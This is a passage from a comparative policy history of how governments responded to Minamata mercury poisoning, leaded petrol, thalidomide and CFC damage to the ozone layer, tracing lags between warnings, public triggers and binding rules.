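Numbness has many causes, so a low certification rate does not prove that the criteria are wrong. But one analysis identified 944 people who met even the strict 1977 criteria, and the authorities had certified only 316 of them by 1992. Japan's psychiatric and neurological society concluded in 1998 that the criteria were medically invalid.

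Under a settlement in 1995–96, about 10,000 uncertified people each received 2.6 million yen and dropped their claims, while neither Chisso nor the state admitted liability. A group in Osaka refused the settlement and continued its lawsuit. In October 2004 the Supreme Court held the national and prefectural governments liable in that case and ruled that the criteria should be looser, but the government did not change them. A 2009 law offered another round of payments of 2.1 million yen each, again without any admission of liability. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that more people should receive relief (The Japan Times, *Minamata disease's 57th anniversary marked in ceremony*, 2013).

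By March 2026 the authorities in Kumamoto and neighbouring Kagoshima had received about 33,000 applications and certified 2,284 people, according to a Kyodo report in MGR Online's *70 ปี โรคมินามาตะ บาดแผลพิษปรอทในญี่ปุ่นที่ยังไม่สิ้นสุด*. More than 1,000 applicants were still waiting. In September 2011 the number of people certified was 2,273. A certified patient receives at least 10 million yen and medical costs.

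The lawsuits continue. The Osaka District Court ruled against the state in September 2023, and the government appealed. The environment ministry objected that the judgment was "not science" (河野, *国が控訴｢水俣病訴訟｣本質は食中毒事件の新見解*, 2023). About 1,500 people were still in court in May 2026 (정, *미나마타병 70년 위령식*). On 20 October the Tokyo High Court heard arguments in a Niigata case against the state and Showa Denko's successor, according to the Communist Party's newspaper (しんぶん赤旗, *水俣被害者 救済早く*, 2026).

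Nobody knows how many people the mercury harmed, because no government has surveyed the whole exposed population. 정 reports that an earlier proposal to examine about 470,000 people was never carried out and that the survey planned for 2026 covers about 1,000. Victims' groups asked the ministry to cancel the 2026 survey because it could not show the full extent of the damage, according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Begin Minamata Disease Survey as Early as This Year*.

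### The five dates

| Date | Minamata |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | 3 November 1956, Kumamoto University blames contaminated fish and suspects the factory |
| First official dismissal or clearance | 11 September 1957, the health ministry says that the prefecture cannot ban the fish |
| Public trigger | January 1965, the Niigata outbreak; the riot of 2 November 1959 had made national news without leading to a rule |
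| First binding rule | By December 1970, the Pollution Diet's law on factory effluent |
| Reform that measurably cut the harm or exposure | None: Chisso ended the process in May 1968 for commercial reasons |

The warning lag is about fourteen years. The trigger lag is nearly six years if counted from the Niigata outbreak, or eleven if counted from the riot. The last row is based partly on an unusual record of exposure, the umbilical cords that Japanese families traditionally keep from their children's births. Harada began collecting cords from around the Shiranui Sea in 1968, and the methylmercury in them rose and fell with the factory's acetaldehyde production.

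## Lead in petrol

For about forty years, the American companies that put lead in petrol paid for most of the research on whether it did harm. They therefore had less need to hide evidence than Chisso, which concealed its own cat experiment to protect its factory. In October 1924 five workers making the additive died, and several cities and states banned the fuel. The manufacturer suspended sales the following May. A government committee cleared the fuel in January 1926, and the federal government did not limit lead in petrol until 1973. That reform came half a century after the public anger and owed a good deal to the catalytic converter, a pollution-control device that lead ruins.

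### Why the companies chose lead

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and then ignites it. Higher compression gets more work out of each gallon, but with ordinary American petrol in the early 1920s, it made the mixture burn sixty or seventy times too fast. Drivers heard this as a "knock", and it could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, president of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, explained the problem to a federal conference in May 1925, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). He thought engines built for higher compression could be at least 50% more efficient.

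Kettering's researchers knew of several ways to prevent knock. Alcohol did not knock at high compression, and neither did petrol mixed with 40% benzol, a fuel made from coal. Adding 3% iodine or 2% aniline, a chemical used in dyes, worked as well as the benzol, but neither was available in large enough quantities. With tetraethyl lead, only about one part in 1,300 was needed. The burnt lead fouled spark plugs, so the researchers added a bromine compound that carried it out through the exhaust.

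Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the conference that chemists there knew of other substances that should stop knocking. But none of the alternatives Kettering described worked in amounts as small as lead did, and the companies behind lead were powerful. Kovarik's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* explains that General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had formed Ethyl together. The chemical company du Pont made most of the additive and owned a third of General Motors.

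### Deaths at the plants

In October 1922, before sales of leaded petrol began, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). One of the Service's directors opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on industry for data. When the Surgeon General, who headed the Service, asked du Pont about the risk, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that nobody had any experimental data.

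Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923. Concentrated tetraethyl lead, the additive it contained, enters the body through the skin and lungs and attacks the nervous system. At du Pont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, more than 300 workers were poisoned in about two years. The men called the plant the House of the Butterflies because their poisoned colleagues snatched at imaginary insects. At least four workers died at Deepwater and two at General Motors' site in Dayton, Ohio.

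The public learned of the danger in October 1924, when five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey died within five days and 35 others became severely ill. Newspapers wrote about "looney gas". Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in the liquid in front of reporters, although he had recently taken a long holiday to recover from lead poisoning. In Cohen's terms this was interpretive denial, because he accepted that the workers had died but disputed the cause. By contrast, a du Pont manager admitted at the 1925 conference that design mistakes at one of the company's plants had led to deaths.

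New York City banned leaded petrol for more than three years, and New York State, Philadelphia and other places banned it for shorter periods. The Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labour group that Henderson advised, called for united opposition to the fuel.

The federal Bureau of Mines was already testing exhaust fumes on animals, with money from General Motors. The first contract, in September 1923, let the Bureau report its final conclusions fairly freely, but by August 1924 Ethyl had obtained the right to approve anything the Bureau published. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters because the word might prejudice people if the letters leaked. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau announced that it had found no danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, called the report inadequate.

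### The study of 252 men

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). The Surgeon General's conference passed a resolution praising that decision on 20 May, although Rosner and Markowitz date the suspension to the end of the conference. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, told the delegates that no federal law allowed him to restrict the fuel. He could investigate and publish, but only states and cities could ban it.

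Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. His opponents worried more about the streets than the factories. Joseph Aub, who studied lead at Harvard, calculated that treating all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year, and he wanted evidence that this was safe before sales resumed. Alice Hamilton, an authority on industrial poisons, said that regulators might control a factory but not a whole country. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson had predicted in April that the harm would grow too gradually for people to notice until leaded petrol was in nearly universal use.

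The conference asked for a committee of seven experts, paid from public funds, to report by January if possible. Government doctors examined 252 men in and around Dayton and Cincinnati, where drivers had used leaded petrol since 1923:

- 36 men drove cars on ordinary petrol and 77 drove cars on leaded petrol.
- 21 worked in garages or handled fuel without lead, and 57 did similar work with leaded petrol.
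- 61 worked in factories with a known lead hazard, which allowed the doctors to check that their tests could detect lead.

The doctor who took the men's job histories gave each man a random number, and none of the other examiners knew which group each man was in. They measured the lead in the men's faeces and counted their stippled red blood cells, which have dark specks that can be a sign of lead absorption.

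The two groups of drivers had almost identical results, with stippled cells in 12% of each. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed more lead than those who did not, and about 15% of them excreted an amount the committee considered raised, compared with over 80% of the factory workers. Nobody in the petrol groups had clear symptoms of lead poisoning after about two years of exposure. The committee wrote that the stippling suggested "a beginning storage of lead" in the garage workers, although LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* says that nobody at the time recognised it as a warning sign.

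The study carefully hid from its examiners which group each man was in, but it could not show whether leaded exhaust was safe for the public. It included no women or children. The Dayton drivers who used ordinary petrol breathed the same street air as those who used leaded petrol, so comparing them would miss any harm that exhaust did to both groups. People had also breathed little leaded exhaust by then, since Ethyl had sold about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol in 27 months, while Americans were burning 12 billion gallons of petrol a year.

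The committee found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if states regulated it properly. It also warned that longer use might cause chronic disease, said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's medical school and one of the committee's seven members, had told the May conference that the evidence showed a clear hazard. A second conference adopted the report unanimously on 19 January 1926, and sales could resume. The Public Health Service drafted safety rules, but only the states could put them into force.

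Public research then lapsed. Rosner and Markowitz report that Ethyl and the scientists it employed carried out the later studies. One of them, Robert Kehoe, argued that because the committee had found no immediate danger, "the industry most concerned" should pay for further work, under the Public Health Service's supervision. In 1928 he reported that he had found no evidence of a hazard.

The stage model's term "denial" fits the Bureau of Mines report better than the committee's. The committee could defend a temporary clearance on the evidence it had, but the clearance became permanent because nobody outside the industry did the follow-up work that was supposed to test it.

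### Kehoe's burden of proof

Kehoe's defence of leaded petrol had three parts. The first was that lead in the body was natural. For the 1925 conference he had tested men in Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had sold leaded petrol, and he found lead in the excreta of all of the first ten he analysed. Edsall and Aub replied that healthy people rarely excrete lead, and Edsall thought Kehoe had made a technical error or overlooked some exposure. Government chemists then found small amounts of lead in ten laboratory workers with no known exposure. Kehoe was probably right that ordinary Americans carried lead, but this did not show that the lead was natural.

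The second part was that the body could cope with lead. Kehoe held that people excreted about as much lead as they took in, and that poisoning began only above a threshold of about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood.

The third part concerned the burden of proof. At the 1925 conference Kehoe promised that Ethyl would stop selling the fuel at once if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said that nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinions". Henderson wanted the opposite rule, that no company could introduce such a substance for general use until someone had proved it harmless. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that Kehoe's position led to the lead industry regulating itself voluntarily.

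Asking for evidence is reasonable, but the lead industry controlled most of the research that could produce it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead*, Kehoe ran a laboratory that the lead industries had founded, the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The history *Round and Round It Goes* describes how the industry, and Kehoe in particular, dominated American lead research after the early 1920s. Unlike tobacco companies, which later ran a campaign of doubt about cigarettes, the lead industry could usually point to a real shortage of unfavourable studies.

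### Patterson and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged the claim that lead in the body was natural. In a 1965 paper, he used the amounts of lead in rocks, soil and water to estimate how much people would absorb without industry, and compared this with how much they carried. According to Caltech, he concluded that Americans might have up to 100 times as much lead in their bodies as their preindustrial ancestors, and were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". If so, Kehoe's supposedly unexposed men were contaminated too, and could not show how much lead was natural. Patterson and his colleagues later measured lead in old layers of Greenland snow and found that levels had risen most steeply after 1940. These results showed large-scale contamination, but not that it was making anyone ill.

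Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, investigated whether lead harmed children who had no obvious lead poisoning. In a 1979 study, he and his colleagues collected baby teeth from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, because teeth store lead for years while blood mostly reflects recent exposure. The 58 children with high lead levels in their teeth scored about four points lower on an IQ test than the 100 with low levels, and the differences in family background that the team measured did not explain the gap. Teachers also rated the classroom behaviour of more than 2,000 children, and reported more problems in those with more lead in their teeth.

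A study of this kind cannot rule out every other cause, and the lead industry tried for years to discredit Needleman. But later research confirmed his conclusions, and they were fatal to Kehoe's threshold. (Needleman was not a neutral judge of his opponent. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, calls Kehoe the lead industry's "designated spokesman".)

### The American phase-down

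The first federal limit did not depend on either man's work. Needleman's study appeared six years later, and officials deliberately avoided relying on Patterson's. Bridbord and Hanson drafted the rule as young employees of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009), they write that they could not calculate from Patterson's results how much lead to allow in petrol. They also feared that if the industry discredited him in court, the rule would be overturned too.

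The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the EPA the power that Cumming had lacked in 1925. The agency first proposed a limit in February 1972, based on a link between lead in air and lead in blood. After scientists pointed out weaknesses in the data, it put more weight on the lead in dust and soil near roads, which young children swallow.

Much of the opposition came from inside the government. Elliot Richardson, the health secretary, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Many public health officials worried that the rule would draw attention away from lead paint, which was causing the most severe poisoning in children. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 made the rule harder to defend, because refiners would need more oil to make unleaded fuel of the same quality. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, went to court, and in October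 the judges gave the EPA 30 days to decide. The agency issued its rule on 6 December 1973, aiming to cut lead emissions from cars to 60–65% below their 1971 level by 1980.

Ethyl sued, and a three-judge appeal panel set the rule aside in January 1975. The full court restored it in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* on 19 March 1976. The Clean Air Act let the agency control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" health. The court held that a significant risk was enough and that regulators did not have to wait for proof of actual harm, so Kehoe's argument about proof no longer had legal force.

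Average blood lead fell by 37% during the national health survey of 1976–1980, in parallel with the amount of lead used in petrol. Lead in food and paint was also declining, so a parallel fall in one country is not conclusive, but Bridbord and Hanson cite studies on six continents that found the same close relationship. The share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms per decilitre fell by 98% between 1976–1980 and 1999–2002. Industry witnesses had warned that the rule might endanger as many as 50 refineries, but only one, which was small and old, closed and blamed the rule.

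The EPA lowered the limit to a tenth of a gram of lead per gallon starting in 1986, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Other countries took longer. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* credits the World Health Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme with completing the removal of leaded petrol worldwide. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

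### How much the catalytic converter did

Leaded petrol would probably have disappeared from American filling stations even if nobody had proved that it was harmful. The Clean Air Act required large cuts in carbon monoxide and smog-forming gases from new cars. Manufacturers chose to meet this requirement with catalytic converters, which lead disables. The EPA therefore required a supply of nearly lead-free petrol for the new cars, and sales of leaded petrol would have shrunk as drivers scrapped their old ones. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed petrol without lead. Opponents of the EPA's separate health rule argued that it was unnecessary because leaded petrol would disappear anyway.

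The health rule still mattered because it cut the lead that older cars emitted. It would also have limited lead if a new engine had met the other standards on leaded petrol, and it gave countries without converters a reason to act. Converters were probably the main reason leaded petrol was phased out, and the health evidence sped this up. It is unclear by how many years, because both rules took effect in the mid-1970s and the fall in blood lead reflects the two together.

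Public anger about lead in petrol contributed little to either rule. The environmental movement of the 1960s helped produce the Clean Air Act, but it was concerned with much more than lead. Downs's account fits the 1920s better, since alarm over Bayway subsided after a quick official answer while exposure to lead grew.

### The five dates

| Date | Lead in petrol (United States) |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | October 1924, the Workers' Health Bureau opposes the fuel; Clark's warning of October 1922 was private |
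| First official dismissal or clearance | About 31 October 1924, the Bureau of Mines reports no danger to the public; the committee's clearance follows in January 1926 |
| Public trigger | 26–30 October 1924, the Bayway deaths; no comparable event preceded the 1973 rule |
| First binding rule | 6 December 1973, the EPA's limit on lead in petrol |
| Reform that measurably cut the harm or exposure | The mid-1970s, the EPA's limit together with lead-free petrol for cars with converters |

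The warning lag is 49 years, or 51 if Clark's letter counts. The trigger lag is also 49 years, although it is doubtful that Bayway triggered anything in 1973. The bans of the 1920s do not count as the first binding rule because each covered only one city or state. Measuring to the court's decision of March 1976, when the limit became secure, would add more than two years to both lags.

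## Thalidomide in three countries

Thalidomide, a sedative that damaged unborn children, injured about 5,000 in West Germany, hundreds in Britain and very few in the United States. Yet the United States was the first of the three to legislate, tightening its drug laws less than three months after thalidomide became national news there. By comparison, the American government took 49 years to limit lead in petrol. Congress could act quickly on thalidomide because Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill, which had grown out of an inquiry into drug prices.

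### A sedative sold as harmless

Chemie Grünenthal, a family-run West German company, developed thalidomide in the 1950s as a safer alternative to barbiturates. Even high doses did not kill laboratory animals, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, and the company assumed they would not kill people either. Nobody had tested the drug on pregnant women. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as Contergan, without a prescription, and the drinks company Distillers began selling it in Britain in 1958. *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* says the marketing deliberately gave the impression that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Many women took it for morning sickness.

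Nerve damage was the first sign of trouble with thalidomide. At the end of 1960 Leslie Florence, a British doctor, wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken the drug for between eight months and two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that they had tingling feet and hands, cramps and some loss of coordination, and that the symptoms eased when they stopped taking it.

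The birth defects were harder to trace. Thalidomide stops an embryo's arms and legs from forming if the mother takes it between about the 35th and 49th days of pregnancy, and a few tablets in that period were enough to cause defects. Doctors who saw babies with hands attached to their shoulders considered heredity, pollution and nuclear radiation. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, asked the mothers which drugs they had taken, and about a fifth mentioned Contergan. Many others had thought it too harmless to mention, and when he asked about it by name, half of the mothers remembered taking it. In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride found severe defects in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with about 1.5% of births generally.

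Lenz warned Grünenthal in mid-November 1961. The company resisted for about ten days and withdrew the drug after a Sunday newspaper published his suspicions. Distillers followed within a week. Denial of the birth defects was therefore brief, although Grünenthal had been receiving complaints about nerve damage since 1959.

*The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that thalidomide harmed some 5,000 children in West Germany, many of whom died young, and at least 10,000 worldwide. In Britain, several hundred affected children survived infancy.

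### Kelsey's refusal

In the United States, a 1938 law required a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The company could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180. In September 1960 the American firm William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, and the FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. By then regulators in Canada and 20 European and African countries had approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*.

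Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor. Each time she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, the sixty days started again. Florence's letter made her worry that a drug that damaged adults' nerves might also harm a fetus. Merrell pressed her repeatedly before withdrawing the application in March 1962.

But she could not stop the company from giving the drug away. The 1938 law exempted drugs under investigation, and the FDA hardly supervised the tests. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. The doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten deformed babies whose mothers took tablets supplied in the United States. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*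 gives 17, probably because it includes mothers who obtained the drug abroad. Both counts may be too low, given how casually doctors ran the trials.

### A bill about prices

Kefauver's Senate subcommittee on monopoly had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959. Its staff calculated that prednisolone, an arthritis drug, cost 1.6 cents a tablet to make and nearly 30 cents to buy. Kefauver believed that companies patented slight variations on existing drugs and promoted them with exaggerated claims. Doctors had little reason to be sceptical because their patients paid for the drugs. His bill would have weakened drug patents and required companies to prove that their products worked.

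President Kennedy supported parts of this before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. On 15 March 1962 he told Congress that consumers had a right to protection from "unsafe or worthless drugs", in his *Special Message on Protecting the Consumer Interest* (1962). In April he endorsed the bill in a *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing* (1962), noting that the bill followed 28 months of investigation and hearings. But in June officials from his administration and the industry presented the subcommittee with an alternative that left patents alone. Kefauver protested, the administration dropped its support, and the bill seemed dead.

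On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's refusal. Kennedy gave her a medal, and the bill returned with new clauses that the FDA had drafted. Both houses passed it unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

The Kefauver-Harris amendments, as the law became known, made four main changes:

- A company had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug did what the company claimed. The evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.
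- Before testing a drug on people, the company had to give the FDA the results of its animal tests and a plan for the trials. The FDA could stop a trial, and the rules required patients' consent.
- A drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had missed a deadline.
- Advertisements had to keep to the effects the company had proved and summarise the side effects.

Kefauver lost most of what he had wanted on drug prices. The law's new effectiveness test would probably not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The FDA had kept it off the market under the old safety rule. Only the law's controls on human trials dealt with what had gone wrong in the United States.

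### Britain and West Germany

Britain had no law requiring anyone to review a drug's safety before it went on sale. In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs to carry out such reviews, and companies cooperated voluntarily. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas explain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that British companies did not have to give formal proof that a drug worked until the Act took effect in 1971.

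The best-known burst of public anger in Britain came four years after the Act. In September 1972 the *Sunday Times* began a campaign to make Distillers pay the children more. The families' lawsuits were still pending, so the government obtained an injunction against an article about how the company had tested the drug. The campaign led Distillers to raise its offer to about £20 million in 1973. Britain had reformed drug testing before the campaign began, which is the reverse of the order in the stage model.

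West Germany's parliament had passed a medicines law in 1961, a few months before Lenz's warning. It required companies to register new drugs but not to prove them safe. An amendment in 1964 made companies submit reports of their tests. A 1976 law, in force from 1978, was the first to make approval depend on evidence that a drug was safe and effective. In the meantime, prosecutors charged Grünenthal's managers and scientists. The trial opened in 1968 and ended in December 1970 without a verdict, after the company agreed to pay the victims 100 million marks in return for giving up their claims.

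### How much the ready bill mattered

In *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, Wilson attributes the American law to a disaster so catastrophic and visible that inaction became politically damaging. He does not mention Kefauver's bill. If the scale of the disaster explained the law, West Germany should have acted first and most strictly.

The requirement to prove effectiveness is the best evidence that the existing bill mattered. The requirement came from an inquiry into overpriced drugs, and legislators starting from scratch after thalidomide would have had little reason to write it. The 1938 law had a similar history. Congress had been debating a food and drug bill since 1933 and passed one after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people.

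But the bill would probably have failed without thalidomide. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law to national shock rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation, and an FDA oral history also expresses doubt that Congress would otherwise have passed anything. The news from Europe gave Kefauver the votes he had lacked for his proposal, which is roughly what Kingdon meant by a policy window.

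I think the strongest alternative explanation for the American lead is that the United States already had an agency that reviewed drugs before sale. Congress only had to extend its powers, while Britain and West Germany had to create a system. This explains why an American law was easier to write, but the agency had existed for decades without Congress giving it these powers. Three countries are too few to separate this explanation from the effect of the bill.

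The strength of the industry explains less. The United States had the largest pharmaceutical industry in the world, and West Germany had the second-largest. West Germany's government was friendly to its drug companies, and that may have mattered more than their size. West Germany's parliament had also just passed a medicines law, so it had no pending bill that still needed a majority.

The story was also easier for American politicians to embrace, because they could praise Kelsey, whereas a West German minister would have had to explain why nobody had checked the drug. And Americans were reacting to thousands of injured children in Europe as well as the few at home. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the number of victims within a country does not determine how fast it legislates, but it does not show that the size of a disaster is irrelevant.

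### What the amendments cost

The economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law left consumers worse off. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he reported that American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of this fall the law had caused, he built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from past prescriptions and spending on doctors, and fitted it to the years before the law. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the years after, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

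Fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors, they would have abandoned new drugs after a few years of experience, and sales would have dropped. Before 1962, sales mostly did not drop. Hospitals, which often had expert committees choosing their drugs, bought fewer new ones at first, but within four years they had come round to the ordinary doctors' view and were buying about as large a share as everyone else.

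Peltzman estimated that by 1970 consumers were losing $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. On pessimistic assumptions about the old drugs, the law saved consumers about $139 million of waste, or $56 million if doctors gradually stopped prescribing the bad ones. The net loss equaled a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases. These figures leave out safety, which he covered in a separate study. There he suggested that a higher risk of another thalidomide would be worth accepting if it brought major new treatments sooner.

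Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings in 1973 partly to rebut Peltzman. FDA officials testified that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years, though Peltzman later replied that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a decline. The officials also refused to put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. When Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Americans were missing, Peltzman said that he was not a pharmacologist and that his argument depended as much on drugs nobody had developed. He did mention two heart drugs sold in Britain. One, practolol, turned out to damage patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew the tablets a few years later.

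William Wardell, a pharmacologist, supplied the medical detail that Peltzman lacked. He compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, and concluded that Americans had lost more from the "drug lag", the delay in new drugs reaching the United States, than they had gained in safety. The FDA took his work more seriously than Peltzman's. Part of the lag came from how the agency applied the law. It approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff blamed one very distrustful official. In 1974 Wardell testified that the agency had improved markedly.

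FDA officials still had more reason to fear approving a bad drug than rejecting a good one. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing on its failure to approve a drug. Patients injured by a drug can testify, but people who would have benefited from an unapproved one usually do not know it.

Grabowski and colleagues ran a better test of Peltzman's claim by comparing the United States with Britain, which had similar companies and a looser law. They measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, that number fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, so something besides the American law was making new drugs harder to find. It may have been a shortage of good research opportunities, greater caution after thalidomide or more elaborate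 safety tests. After allowing for the British trend, they estimated that the amendments had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. The comparison is imperfect because the British figures include only two years before 1962 and British companies also developed drugs for the American market. But it makes Peltzman's claim that the law caused the whole decline hard to defend.

Peltzman's estimate of waste also looks low. The amendments applied to drugs already on sale, and by 1984 the FDA had judged about a third of those approved between 1938 and 1962 to be ineffective. Experts had doubts about 16 of 80 drugs in his 1960–62 sample, but he had classed only eight of those as possibly ineffective. He also left out combinations of older ingredients, which the FDA reviewed and experts criticised heavily. The law probably made new drugs scarcer and more expensive, but it also removed many drugs that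 did not work. Whether it did more good than harm depends largely on how many disasters it prevented, and nobody has a reliable count.

### The five dates

| Date | United States | Britain | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | November 1961, Lenz | November 1961, Lenz | November 1961, Lenz |
| First official dismissal or clearance | None: Kelsey refused clearance | None: the drug needed no safety clearance | None: the drug needed no safety clearance |
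| Public trigger | 15 July 1962, the *Washington Post* story | December 1961, Distillers withdraws the drug | 26 November 1961, a newspaper reports Lenz's suspicions |
| First binding rule | 10 October 1962, the Kefauver-Harris amendments | October 1968, the Medicines Act | June 1964, the amendment on test reports |
| Reform that measurably cut the harm or exposure | None after 1962: the FDA had used the 1938 law to keep the drug off the market | None: Distillers had withdrawn the drug | None: Grünenthal had withdrawn the drug |

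The warning lag is about eleven months in the United States, nearly seven years in Britain and just over two and a half years in West Germany. Counting from Florence's letter about nerve damage would add eleven months to each. The American trigger lag is under three months, while the British and West German trigger lags are almost the same as their warning lags. The West German lag would be nearly fifteen years if measured to the 1976 law. Britain's long lag is misleading because its voluntary committee was reviewing new drugs well before Parliament made the review compulsory.

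## CFCs and the ozone layer

Governments agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) before anyone could name a person the gases had harmed, whereas Kefauver got his votes after thalidomide had injured thousands of children. In 1974 two chemists predicted that CFCs would thin the ozone layer, and in 1987 the Montreal Protocol committed its members to halving their use of the gases. People who want governments to act early on other predicted dangers, including AI, often cite this treaty, but it took thirteen years, and during that time a hole that nobody had predicted opened in the ozone layer.

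### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause skin cancer. CFCs contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foams because they are not poisonous, do not burn and react with almost nothing.

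That stability is also the problem. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains that CFCs circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without breaking down. Once they drift above most of the ozone, ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

1. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
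2. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, and the two form ordinary oxygen and a free chlorine atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

The chlorine atom can then start again. It may destroy something like 100,000 ozone molecules before other gases lock it into a stable compound.

Ozone loss is faster over Antarctica and involves different reactions. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air that becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surfaces of these clouds, the stable compounds turn back into forms of chlorine that spring sunlight can split. Most of the destruction therefore happens within a few weeks each year.

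### A prediction without a victim

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of a CFC in the air across the Atlantic. He wrote in 1973 that it posed no conceivable hazard. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gas would end up. Rain did not wash it out and nothing near the ground broke it down, so it had to reach the stratosphere. They published the argument in *Nature* in June 1974. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear warning to that year but acknowledges that scientists may have missed earlier clues.

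Nobody had observed any loss of ozone. The case against CFCs rested on laboratory chemistry and computer models, and the models' estimates changed widely. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, with a possible range of 2% to 20%. Its central estimate rose to more than 16% in 1979 and fell to between 2% and 4% by 1984.

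DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard. Kehoe had made nearly the same promise about leaded petrol fifty years earlier, when DuPont was making the lead additive. Industry spokesmen called the theory an untested hypothesis and asked for several more years of research. This was literal denial, although it was reasonable to doubt the estimates when they were changing so much.

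Consumers moved faster than the government. About half of the CFCs that Americans used went into spray cans, and after newspapers reported the predicted ozone damage in the autumn of 1974, many people switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. The household-products company S. C. Johnson gave up CFC propellants in 1975, and Oregon passed a ban. Sales had already dropped a long way when federal agencies banned most CFC aerosols in March 1978. Consumers could recognise a spray can, and the alternative was cheap, but they had no such choice about the coolant in a refrigerator. Spray cans are therefore a small exception to Wilson's point that buyers cannot act on a risk they cannot observe.

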